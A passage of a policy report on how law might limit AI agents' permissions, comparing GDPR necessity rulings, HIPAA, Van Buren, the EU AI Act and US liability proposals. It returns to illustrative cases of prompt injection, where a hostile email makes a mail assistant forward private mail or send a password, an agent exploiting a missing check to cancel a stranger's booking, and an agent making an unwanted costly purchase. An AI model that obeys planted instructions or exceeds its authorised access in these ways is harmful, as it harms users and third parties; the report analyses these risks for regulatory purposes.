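An organisation also needs a legal ground for using personal data. Consent is one ground, and the other five require the use to be necessary for something, such as performing a contract or pursuing a legitimate interest.

### Facebook and data from other websites

Facebook is free and earns money from advertising tailored to each user. To tailor the ads, Meta built user profiles partly from data it collected outside Facebook, such as visits to other companies' websites and activity on Instagram. Users accepted this in the general terms when they clicked "Sign up". In 2019, Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, prohibited Meta from requiring users to accept the processing of this outside data in order to use Facebook. Meta sued, and a court in Düsseldorf asked the Court of Justice of the European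 Union whether the processing could count as necessary.

In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court held that processing is necessary for a contract only if it is "objectively indispensable" for a purpose that is integral to what the company owes the user. The company must be able to show that the main subject matter of the contract cannot be achieved without the processing. Processing does not qualify just because it is useful or mentioned in the contract. There must also be no "workable, less intrusive alternatives". If a contract covers several services that can run independently, the test applies to each one separately.

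Neither justification before the Court seemed to meet the test of necessity. Personalised content is useful, but Facebook could offer an equivalent service without it. People can also use each of Meta's products without the others, so seamless use of them together did not seem necessary. The Court left the final check of the facts to the German judges.

Under the legitimate interest ground, even necessary processing can be unlawful, because the interests of the people affected may override the company's. The Court held that users' interests overrode the company's in personalised advertising, since users could not reasonably expect it without their consent, even on a free service. The formal ruling, which the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency reproduces in *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement*, also requires the company to have told users which interest it was pursuing.

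### Titles on train tickets

SNCF Connect, which sells French rail tickets online, required every customer to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame". The association Mousse complained to the CNIL, the French data protection authority. The CNIL rejected the complaint in 2021, partly because addressing customers by title is common practice. Mousse challenged that decision, and the French Council of State referred the case to the Court of Justice.

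The Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) accepted that writing to customers can be integral to selling rail travel, since the seller, SNCF Connect, has to send the ticket and announce changes to the journey. But the company did not need to know a customer's gender to do this. The Court describes generic greetings as "a workable and less intrusive solution" in its press release, *GDPR and rail transport* (2025). The company apparently used such greetings already, and a wrong title would not have affected anyone's journey.

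The company's better argument, as reported by Euronews (2025), was that it needed to know customers' gender to offer women-only carriages on night trains. The Court replied that this could justify asking passengers who wanted that service, but not asking every customer, including those who travel by day.

SNCF Connect and the French government also argued that the Court should take social customs into account. The Court refused, because customs are not part of the GDPR's test for what is necessary for a legitimate interest. It also rejected the argument that customers could object to the use of their title afterwards, because a right to object presupposes that the processing was lawful. By the same reasoning, a developer could not defend an unneeded permission by pointing out that users can switch it off.

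### The minimum necessary rule for medical records

American health privacy law has a similar test, but with more exceptions and a softer standard than "objectively indispensable". Rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) require organisations such as hospitals and insurers to "make reasonable efforts" to limit health information to the minimum necessary for the intended purpose (quoted in National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics, 2016).

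*Minimum Necessary Requirement*, guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services, explains how organisations should apply the requirement. A hospital decides in advance which groups of staff need which types of information. If a group needs entire medical records, the hospital must state and justify this in its policy. Standard protocols are enough for routine disclosures, but the hospital must review each unusual one individually. In some cases, an organisation may rely on another party's statement of what that party needs, if doing so is reasonable.

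The rule does not apply to:

- disclosures to a health care provider, or requests by one, for treatment
- disclosures to the patient
- uses that the patient has authorised
- uses that HIPAA's administrative rules require
- disclosures to HHS for enforcement
- uses that other laws require.

The treatment exception is the most relevant one for agents. A doctor investigating an unexplained symptom often cannot know in advance which part of the record will matter. Under a strict test, the doctor might not see the one entry that explains the illness, so the rule leaves such disclosures to professional judgment. A general-purpose agent also cannot know in advance what it will need. But unlike a doctor, it cannot lose a medical licence for poor judgment, and an exception for open-ended work would exempt the agents with the broadest permissions from the test.

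### How a vague word becomes workable

None of these rules gives a number for how much is too much. They work because of the procedure around the word "necessary".

A company has to state its purpose in advance, which makes it harder to invent one after a complaint. In *Mousse*, the Court held that a company cannot rely on a legitimate interest if it did not tell customers about that interest when it collected their data. A court can then compare the company's practice with a less intrusive alternative, which may be easier than judging necessity in the abstract. For example, judges deciding whether a railway needs to know a customer's title can easily see that it already writes to people without using one.

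The Court of Justice noted in the *Meta* case that the company bears the burden of proving that its purposes are specified and its processing is lawful. A company that bears this burden loses if nobody can establish whether a permission was needed.

Finally, an authority decides individual cases, and its decisions guide later ones. The Court in *Mousse* relied repeatedly on its earlier reasoning about Facebook. Outcomes are still hard to predict, though. The CNIL, a specialist regulator, found the titles necessary, and the Court disagreed almost four years later. Companies would face similar uncertainty about agents for years, and the agents would change much faster than the case law.

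Under this procedure, the mail summariser's send function is excessive. The developer has stated that the assistant summarises incoming mail, and a read-only connector can do that job. To justify the send function, the developer would have to explain why a read-only connector wouldn't work.

Under this procedure, a developer cannot make sending indispensable just by renaming the summariser a "correspondence manager" in the contract. If the product offers both summaries and replies, a court can assess them separately, and the reasoning about night trains suggests that only customers who want replies should have the send function switched on. However, if customers actually buy the product to answer their mail, sending is necessary, and the test does not address the danger that remains.

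### The police officer's search

A law can disregard purpose and depend only on what a person was allowed to access. The US Supreme Court took this approach in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took a bribe to look up a licence plate in a police database. His login was valid, but his department allowed searches only for law enforcement purposes. Prosecutors charged him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The Act makes it a crime to obtain information by exceeding authorised access. It defines this as using permitted access to obtain or alter information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain or alter".

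The case depended on the meaning of the word "so". The government argued that it covered the circumstances of a search, so an officer who searched for private profit was not entitled to the result. The majority read it as referring only to the method of using a computer the person may access. Van Buren was entitled to get licence-plate records that way, and the Court reversed his conviction by six votes to three.

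The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a briefing for members of Congress, illustrates the rule with two folders. A user who is allowed to open Folder Y does not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by taking information from it for a forbidden purpose, but a user who takes information from Folder X, which is off limits, may violate it. The Supreme Court majority called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry".

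A system's settings and login records usually show whether a gate is up, but a user's purpose is harder to prove. Mann's *Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law* quotes Justice Barrett's example of an employee who lawfully takes information from a folder in the morning and unlawfully takes it again in the afternoon for a different purpose. The two log entries might differ only in their time. Barrett also feared that the government's reading would make criminals of millions of people who break a website's rules, for instance by using a pseudonym on Facebook.

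This rule is clear, but it does not cover people who misuse access they legitimately have. An employee allowed to open business records for billing does not violate the Act by opening them to sell to a competitor, although other laws may apply. In dissent, Justice Thomas compared this to trespass, where someone allowed to enter land for one purpose can still trespass by using that entry for another. EPIC, a privacy group, concluded in *Supreme Court Rules Officer's Improper Access to License Plate Record* (2021) that the United States needed broader privacy legislation to deal with such misuse.

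In a footnote, the Court also declined to decide whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies do too. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of an employer that forbids staff to open the "games" folder but does not lock it. An employee who plays solitaire might have passed a closed gate, though other parts of the opinion suggest otherwise.

### Access and purpose in the case of agents

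The two approaches often lead to different conclusions about an agent. The comparison below uses only their reasoning, because the hacking law punishes people who act intentionally and the GDPR covers only personal data.

| Situation | Test of access | Test of purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A summariser has a send function and never uses it | No breach | Excessive |
| A hostile email makes an assistant forward private mail | No breach by the assistant, whose login is valid | Breach |
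| An agent cancels a stranger's gym booking through a missing check | Depends on whether the gym's rules count as a gate | Depends on whether the user's purpose or the gym's counts |
| An assistant for "any task" holds every available permission | No breach | Probably no breach |

Every call in the mailbox theft used a valid login, which shows why a test of access alone is too weak for agents. A hijacked assistant resembles Van Buren in this respect, except that it takes no bribe and its owner doesn't know who is directing it.

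The gym case raises the question that the Supreme Court left open in its footnote. If only technical barriers count, the missing check left the gate up and the agent was free to cancel the booking, but if the gym's rules also count, the gate was down even though no technical barrier enforced them. The question matters more for agents that persistently search for missing checks than it did for an employee playing solitaire.

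Purpose should, however, be easier to prove for an agent than for a police officer. An investigator doesn't have to guess at a motive if the application has saved the user's request, the developer's instructions and the text the model read. The investigator can compare, for example, the request "summarise today's mail" with a tool call that sends a password to an unknown address. The comparison should use those saved inputs and not the model's explanation of its own behavior, which may be wrong. The comparison is much less useful when the request is vague.

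### A purpose that covers everything

A developer can remove excess by adding purposes, without changing the agent. If the mail connector's purpose is to summarise mail, four of its six functions are excess. Adding "find old messages" makes search necessary, and adding "answer routine mail" makes send necessary. Once the developer has also added "pass messages to colleagues" and "tidy the mailbox", none of the six functions is excess.

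In general, suppose a purpose P consists of tasks t₁, t₂ and so on, and N(t) is the set of permissions that a task t needs. Then

N(P) = N(t₁) ∪ N(t₂) ∪ …

The excess is G − N(P), where G is the set of permissions the agent has and N(P) is the set it needs for its purpose P. Adding a task to P can enlarge N(P) but never shrink it, so for a fixed G the excess can only fall or stay the same. If P is "help the user with any task", N(P) contains every permission that any conceivable task might need. Almost no permission is then excessive, not even access to the user's bank account, medical records or employer's servers.

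A necessity test therefore limits how much power an agent has beyond what its stated purpose requires, but not its total power. Even if a regulator enforced the test perfectly, agents could become more powerful every year, as long as their stated purposes expanded at the same rate.

The necessity test still limits a general-purpose assistant slightly, because less intrusive alternatives count against necessity. The assistant doesn't need access to the user's bank account while it plans a holiday, and a developer could grant that access only when the user asks for a payment. A court might well consider this a workable alternative to permanent access. It would reduce the damage an attack could do at any given moment, but over a month the agent could still use every permission it might otherwise have been given at the start.

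A specific purpose doesn't necessarily limit an agent's autonomy either. "Run this warehouse for a year without human involvement" is fairly precise, and an inspector could use it to rule out access to the owner's private email. But it makes unattended operation part of the job, so if the test of excess applied to autonomy, as OWASP's principle of least agency suggests, the purpose would justify the lack of supervision.

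### Requiring specific purposes

A regulator need not accept "any task" as a purpose. The GDPR already requires purposes to be specified, and a law on agents could do the same. Companies would probably respond by listing many narrow purposes, but an assistant with 200 of them needs nearly as many permissions as one with a single vague purpose, unless the law ties each permission to the purpose that justifies it. The Court's practice of assessing each service separately lends some support to that approach. But someone then has to determine which purpose the agent is pursuing at each step, and if the model decides, a hostile email can influence that decision too.

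The EU's AI Act offers a different way to discourage vague purposes. It defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation (European Commission, *Article 3*). This purpose helps determine whether a system is high-risk and must meet additional requirements. Bertuzzi (2025) writes in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* that the concept is typical of product safety law but "sits oddly" with general-purpose systems. The same chatbot may draft poems and assess job applicants, so its purpose is less obvious than a lift's. Bertuzzi adds that some providers were already excluding high-risk uses in their policies to reduce their exposure.

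The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make such exclusions harder to rely on. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose would include those uses and the system would count as high-risk. This applies especially if the system is capable of those uses and they are reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's marketing promoted it. The guidelines are a non-binding draft, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

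OWASP's categories give developers an incentive to describe an application's purpose broadly, because nothing then counts as excessive. The draft guidelines create the opposite incentive by attaching extra duties to a broad description. The developer of an assistant offered for any task would have to accept those duties or clearly exclude uses such as hiring and credit scoring in all its materials.

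The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues instead that the user of a multi-purpose system defines its intended purpose and may therefore take on the provider's obligations. This reading reflects how people use these systems, but it fits poorly with a definition that refers to the provider's intentions. It would also let developers keep their broad descriptions with few consequences.

Even under the stricter reading, the Act classifies an agent as high-risk based on its area of use, not its autonomy. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that under the draft, human involvement has no effect on this classification. An agent that ranks job applicants for a manager is in the same class as one that rejects them by itself, while an agent that runs an online shop unattended for a year may not be high-risk. Excluding hiring from an agent's stated purpose also doesn't remove any of its permissions, so the agent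 could still read applications and send rejections.

### Judging need task by task

A regulator could also ask what each task requires, rather than what the product's general purpose requires. HIPAA is a practical model for this. A developer could write standard sets of permissions for routine tasks, require individual review for unusual ones, and require a written justification whenever an agent gets access to a whole account.

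The arrangement becomes harder to run as agents become more general. A hospital can describe what its billing staff do in a year, but users of a general agent keep inventing new tasks, so a large share of its work would be unusual. People cannot review all of it carefully, and software that predicts what a task needs still overestimates some needs and underestimates others. HIPAA's option of relying on the requester's own statement would be particularly dangerous, because the requester might be an agent that an attacker has fooled.

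Users can also word a task as broadly as developers describe a product, for example "run my business while I'm away". A regulator could require such a request to be split into smaller tasks, but it would then have to decide how large a task may be, which would in effect set a limit on autonomy. The necessity test cannot supply that limit, because it applies only once the task has been defined.

The *Meta* case includes one limit that doesn't depend on how broad the purpose is. Under the legitimate interest ground, necessary processing is still unlawful if the interests of the people affected outweigh the company's. A law on agents could likewise forbid a necessary permission where the danger to other people is too great. This could protect people like the stranger on the gym's waitlist. But the outcome would depend on how a court weighed the circumstances, so developers would find it hard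 to know in advance whether their agent was lawful.

Fixed limits on access would be more predictable. In *Van Buren*, the database's owner had set the limits, and a company that gives its agent access to everything leaves no limit for the agent to exceed. A legislature could set some limits itself, for example by prohibiting any agent from having permission to transfer more than a certain sum without approval. An inspector could check this in the account settings, and the result would not depend on how the agent's purpose was described. But whatever sum the legislature chose, the limit would inevitably block some necessary and harmless payments.

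## Who answers for an agent's permissions

A law that barred agents from transferring more than a certain sum without approval would have to specify who must comply. OWASP addresses application developers because they choose the agent's tools and logins. But an agent's permissions also depend on the company that trained the model, the person who uses the agent and the services it connects to.

### Four places where permissions are set

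Suppose a software company sells an assistant that answers routine mail. Four parties affect whether it can send a message.

1. **The model developer** trains the model to write tool calls. Training also affects how readily the model sends a message without asking first. Some developers supply ready-made tools as well, such as a mail connector.
2. **The deployer**, here the software company, connects the mail tool, chooses which rights the assistant will request, and decides whether a person must confirm each message.
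3. **The user** signs in to the mailbox and accepts the requested access, perhaps while the agent is already running. Often the only alternative is not to use the product. At work, an administrator may accept on behalf of all staff, so the owner of a mailbox never sees the request.
4. **The mail service** issues the login and checks it at every request. It can also refuse applications it hasn't vetted or limit how many messages they send.

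Any of these parties can stop a message, but not equally well. A hostile email can change what the model writes, so the developer's training of the model is a weaker barrier than a read-only login. The mail service can enforce its limits reliably, but it has little information about the assistant's job, and a request to send looks the same whether the user or an attacker prompted it.

The user can also add permissions. If the deployer requested only read access, the user might connect another mail tool that can send. The user has then done part of the deployer's work, probably without knowing what the deployer knows about what could go wrong.

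### OpenAI's three parties and the ticket to Japan

In their 2023 white paper, Shavit and colleagues name three main parties. The model developer trains the model, which broadly determines its capabilities and behavior. The system deployer builds and runs the application around the model, including its instructions, tools and interface. The user starts the agent and gives it goals. Outside services, such as the mail service, are third parties.

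Companies can share a role. In the paper's example, a software company builds a scheduling assistant on OpenAI's platform. OpenAI develops the model, but it also hosts it and connects it to tools, so both companies are deployers. The software company supplies the template for the invitations the assistant emails. If an invitation goes to the wrong people, a law that holds "the deployer" responsible could apply to either company. Shavit and colleagues leave open how companies that share a role should divide its duties.

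They also expect responsibility to vary with the setting. If a hospital uses an agent for diagnosis, more responsibility may fall on the doctor, who is the user. If a company sells the same agent to consumers as a personal diagnostic tool, more may fall on the company.

Shavit and colleagues' main example is a user outside Japan who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. They list what each party could have done to prevent this. The last column adds a reply that each party could plausibly make.

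| Party | What it could have done | Possible reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | Made the model better at following the user's goals | It did not choose to let the agent buy things |
| Deployer | Required approval before any action | A sensible model would have bought flour |
| User | Not let an unreliable agent make purchases | The deployer offered the agent for shopping |
| Airline | Required a person to confirm the purchase | It received a valid order and payment |

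Every reply has some merit, so each party can blame another. Shavit and colleagues warn that the blame may even fall on a party that could not reasonably have prevented the loss.

The example is hypothetical, but a smaller version has happened. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) cites a Washington Post columnist whose ChatGPT agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs. The report compares three approaches to liability, which emphasise assigning blame, market incentives and quick relief for victims. A quick refund would be more useful for the eggs than an investigation into four parties, but it would be little help for a stolen mailbox, where preventing the next theft matters more.

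Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or company to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, so that somebody has a reason to prevent it. They suggest agreeing on baseline practices for each party and then, after an accident, finding out who didn't follow them. This works if somebody was careless. If all four parties followed the practices and the agent bought the ticket anyway, the method doesn't identify anyone, so a legislator would also need a default rule on who pays. The paper makes no strong recommendation on how to structure accountability, and OpenAI, as a model developer, has an interest in the answer.

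### Provider and deployer in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act defines some of the same terms differently. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The company that OpenAI would call the system deployer is therefore usually a provider under the Act.

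| Party | Term in OpenAI's paper | Term in the AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company that trains and supplies the model | Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose AI model |
| Company that builds a mail assistant on the model and sells it | System deployer | Provider of an AI system |
| Business whose staff use the assistant | User | Deployer |
| Private person who uses it at home | User | Neither |
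| Mail service that accepts its messages | Third party | Neither, merely for accepting them |

If the business in the third row also connects the assistant to its own systems and issues the logins, it becomes a system deployer too in OpenAI's terms, although its status under the Act does not necessarily change.

Most of the Act's duties for AI systems apply only to high-risk ones. Providers must make sure that these systems meet the Act's technical requirements. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces this duty, the first in Article 16, from the consolidated July 2026 text. Under Article 14, providers must also make human oversight possible. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works.

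The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act* explains that the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model already cover them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) considers this deliberate, because legislators wanted a definition that would not need updating whenever the technology changed. It also argues that agents' distinguishing features, such as calling tools on their own and planning over several steps, increase risks the Act already addresses in principle.

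For an ordinary mail assistant, few of these duties apply. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that transparency obligations and the main enforcement framework took effect on 2 August 2026. People who deal with the assistant may therefore have a right to know that it is AI. But because the assistant isn't high-risk, the Act doesn't require the assistant's provider to remove an unneeded send function.

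### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a business can take on a provider's duties by changing a system or how it is used. AI Law Decoded's *Provider vs. Deployer Under the EU AI Act* describes three triggers, any one of which is enough:

- The business puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system so that the system becomes high-risk.

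Latham & Watkins' *Deciphering the EU AI Act* adds that the rule also applies to importers and distributors.

A business can become the provider of a high-risk system by changing a permission, if the change is a substantial modification. This is a change that the original provider did not plan for in its initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. Suppose a vendor sells a high-risk assistant that ranks job applicants for a manager, and a business connects it to a mail account so that it can reject applicants by itself. The business has probably become a provider if the vendor assessed only ranking, but it has probably just used the product if the vendor assessed and documented automatic rejections as an option.

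The same change to an ordinary system can have no effect on anyone's role. A business could connect a general mail assistant to its bank account and let it pay invoices without approval. This makes the assistant far more dangerous, but none of Article 25's triggers applies because paying invoices isn't a high-risk use under the Act. Conversely, a recruiter who asks that assistant to screen applicants may become a provider without changing any permissions. Article 25 works well for keeping somebody responsible for high-risk systems, which is its purpose, but it is a poor way to track who has increased an agent's power.

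Agents also change in ways that don't fit the pattern of a sale followed by a modification. A tool's maker can add a function through an automatic update that neither the vendor nor the business chose, and one agent can pass part of a task to another company's agent. In a summary of the paper *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Smith reports that the draft technical standards only partly address human oversight, transparency when several parties contribute to an action, and behavior that drifts while a system runs. The paper relied on drafts from January 2026, so later versions may have filled some of these gaps.

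The Act also doesn't specify who compensates a victim. The EU proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to a system. Incidents with agents have renewed calls for legislation.

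### State laws on frontier models

California, New York and Illinois regulate large developers of the most capable ("frontier") models. According to IAPP's *A View from DC*, all three require transparency and incident reports, protect whistleblowers, and cap penalties at between $1 million and $3 million.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
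| In effect | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From the start of 2027 |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Required |
| Outside audits | Not required | Not required | Every year, starting in 2028 |

The deadlines and starting dates come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the audit requirement from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

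These laws do not regulate an agent's permissions. A developer can publish its safety framework and report incidents on time while its customers give their agents whatever logins they like. The reports cover critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone, so they would not normally include a mail assistant that forwards one user's private messages to a stranger.

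This is a sensible choice for laws aimed at catastrophes, since a developer's own testing and security matter more there than the settings of a mail tool. The laws could still influence agents indirectly, for example by prompting developers, through audits, to train their models better. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing its law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. But federal legislation could override all three laws, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft bill of that name might do so.

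### Federal proposals on liability

The White House wants to rely on lawsuits instead of new safety rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that experts doubt existing US law covers agents that go rogue. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflict over who pays. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) explains that a company that expects to pay for harm has a financial reason to look for risks before release. This incentive works only if the company can tell in advance that it will be the one paying.

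Members of Congress have proposed different answers:

| Proposal | Who would be liable | For what |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI LEAD Act (2025) | Developers, and in some cases deployers | Defective design, failure to warn and other product claims |
| Trump America AI Act (draft, March 2026) | Developers and deployers | Failing to prevent foreseeable harm |
| Hawley–Murphy bill (October 2026) | Developers and operators of agents | Hacking |
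| CLAIM Act (draft, October 2026) | Developers | Harm that their agents cause |
| SAFE AI Act (draft, December 2026) | Developers | Unintended actions by their models against third parties |

The AI LEAD Act comes closest to assigning liability by what each party controls. According to the National Law Review, deployers could be liable for misuse or unauthorised modifications, but could ask a court to dismiss the claim against them if the developer is available and solvent. If the developer is bankrupt, a victim could therefore still sue the deployer. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes the Trump America AI Act as imposing a duty of care on both developers and deployers.

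The two proposals from October 2026 respond more directly to agents. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that a proposal from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

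The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would do more than assign liability. It would require frontier developers to provide safety frameworks and incident reports, and it would leave states free to set stricter rules (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026) add that government evaluators would work inside AI companies and that the Commerce Secretary could block a dangerous model. Most measures would take effect only after 18 months.

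Its liability rule is limited to third parties, so it fits some of the familiar cases better than others. The stranger who lost a gym booking is clearly a third party, and nobody had told the agent to remove anyone, so the model's developer could be liable even though the gym's software had allowed the cancellation. The person with the ticket to Japan is the agent's own user, so the rule would not help them. In the mailbox theft, the main victim is also the user, but the people whose messages leaked might have a claim.

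A court would also have to decide whose intentions count. Of the attacker, the developer, the deployer and the user, only the attacker intends the mail to be stolen. If the attacker's intention counted, the developer would escape liability whenever prompt injection worked. The more natural reading is that the user's or deployer's intention counts, and the saved instructions would usually show what they intended.

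### Amazon v. Perplexity

Outside services also want a say in what agents may do, and a US appeals court has limited one way they can get it. Perplexity, an AI company, offers an agent that shops on Amazon for its users. Amazon objected, and the dispute became public in November 2025 (Campbell, 2026, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*). In March 2026, a lower court temporarily barred the agent from Amazon (PYMNTS, 2026, *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon*).

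The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted that ban on 4 August 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the judges thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool "accessed" its servers in violation of hacking laws. According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, they reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent. The court also found that a ban "would impair consumer choice", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

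Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

For now, Perplexity probably does not commit a hacking offence when a user sends its agent to shop on Amazon. But the court was ruling on a temporary ban, so it assessed Amazon's chances of winning and did not finally decide the case. It also did not hold that a user's consent overrides every rule a website sets. Rijo writes that retailers now face agents that "no statute lets them bar", which is more than a preliminary ruling on hacking law can establish. Amazon may still have other legal claims, and it can try to block agents technically.

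If the user accesses a site through an agent, the user might also answer for what happens there. That is reasonable for an ordinary purchase, but it fits the gym case badly, because the user asked only to move up a waitlist and did not know that the agent would remove a stranger. US hacking law generally requires intent, so the user might not have broken it. If the company behind the agent had not "accessed" the booking system, the stranger might have no claim against anyone under that law. The Hawley–Murphy bill applies directly to operators and developers, so it would close this gap if it counted the agent's conduct as hacking.

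### The case for regulating deployers

The deployer, the company that builds and runs the application, knows what the agent is for. A model developer sees that thousands of applications have a send function, but only the company behind a particular mail assistant knows whether it should answer mail or just summarise it. Shavit and colleagues note that deployers may know more about the area of use than the model developer or even the user.

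The deployer also holds the credentials or decides which ones to request. It can replace a login that can read and send with a read-only one in an afternoon, and the restriction works even if the model fails. An inspector can check the change in the account settings. A duty on deployers therefore follows naturally from OWASP's first two categories.

The most serious objection is that a deployer cannot change the model, and the deployer's settings control only part of what an agent does. Shavit and colleagues describe how an agent without the function for a forbidden action might email a person and persuade them to take that action. A mail assistant needs to send email, so the deployer cannot remove that function. The deployer can require a person to approve actions, but people miss many dangerous requests, and a small firm cannot retrain a model that works around its limits.

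A deployer might see excellent results on every subtask and still release an agent that often goes wrong, because rare errors accumulate over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors are independent, it completes 50 steps without a mistake only about 61% of the time. This limits the value of testing each subtask separately, which Shavit and colleagues suggest and which one deployer did for an agent that troubleshoots cloud services.

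Deployers choose whether to use an unreliable model for a dangerous job. A deployer that gives such a model access to payroll has made that choice, even if it had no part in training the model.

### The case for regulating model developers

Few companies train frontier models, so a regulator could inspect all of them, but there are far too many deployers to inspect each one. A model developer can also improve thousands of applications by changing one model. Shavit and colleagues suggest training models to prefer the least disruptive action that achieves a goal, and to assume that users would rather not spend money. The second default alone might have prevented the purchase of the ticket to Japan.

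The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) argues that frontier developers are best placed to prevent harm but face the least accountability, partly because courts are unsure whether a model is a product. It proposes state legislation to settle this. A separate model bill (Future of Life Institute, 2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so a victim would not need to prove a defect. A developer could not argue in its defense that a model "acted on its own". Deployers and users would not be liable under this bill. Because the bill is limited to catastrophic harm, it would not cover a stolen mailbox or a lost gym booking.

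The main problem with making model developers responsible is that they usually don't know an application's purpose or control its logins. A call to a send function that is correct in one assistant can leak data in another. A developer that had to pay for every misuse might train its models to refuse ordinary work, or forbid customers to connect email. Shavit and colleagues also point out that a developer cannot guarantee how its model will behave in someone else's application, and may never have intended the model for that use.

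The objection is weaker when a developer can detect the danger without knowing who will deploy its model. For example, it can test whether the model takes destructive shortcuts on routine tasks. The objection is weaker still for tools that the developer ships itself, because the developer decides which functions are on by default.

### Dividing the duty

If one party bore the whole duty, others would have no reason to take some of the cheap precautions available to them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 businesses deploy mail assistants based on the same model, and each expects to lose €2,000 a year to mail theft, or €2 million in total. In 700 of them, the assistant only summarises mail. Switching those assistants to read-only logins costs €50 each, or €35,000, and prevents €1.4 million in losses. The other 300 businesses need their assistants to send mail and still lose €600,000.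 The developer could halve the number of successful attacks through better training, which would cost it €200,000 and save these businesses €300,000.

Both precautions are worth taking. If only deployers are liable, the 700 businesses will change their logins, but the other 300 cannot improve the model. They could threaten to switch to a competitor, though this works only if they can tell which model is safer. If only the developer is liable, it has a reason to improve the model but cannot change anyone's login. It could require read-only access in its contracts, but it would have to find out which customers need to send mail.

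A law could therefore hold deployers responsible for the tools, rights and approval steps they choose, and developers for the model's behavior and the defaults they ship. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill begins to make this division. It includes developers, distributors and deployers in a model's "value chain" if they contributed to the capabilities or "deployment configuration" that resulted in harm. An unneeded send function would be part of the configuration, while a model's tendency to exploit missing checks would fall under its capabilities or training.

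Some harms would still depend on both the developer and the deployer. In the mailbox theft, the developer trained a model that followed a stranger's instructions, and the deployer gave that model a way to send mail. A victim should not have to prove which company contributed more before getting any compensation. One solution is to let the victim claim the full amount from either company and leave the two to divide the cost. This division would be unnecessary for agents such as Claude Code, where one company trains the model and builds the application, though users can still connect tools that the company has never seen.

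## How government guidance uses the categories

Government agencies have mostly adopted the ideas behind OWASP's categories without using the names. From 2024 to 2026, officials in the United States, Singapore and the Five Eyes countries published advice on language models and then on agents. By 2026 they were recommending minimal access and human approval for important actions. They divide the risks differently from OWASP, and their advice is voluntary.

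### The American profile of 2024

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Its supplement on generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), covers twelve risks, from help with building weapons to environmental damage.

None of NIST's twelve risks is excessive agency, although OWASP had published its first entry on the subject the year before. The mailbox theft would fall under three of them. Prompt injection belongs to information security, the leaked mail to data privacy, and a badly vetted mail tool to "value chain and component integration". A company could address all three without asking whether a summariser needs to be able to send mail.

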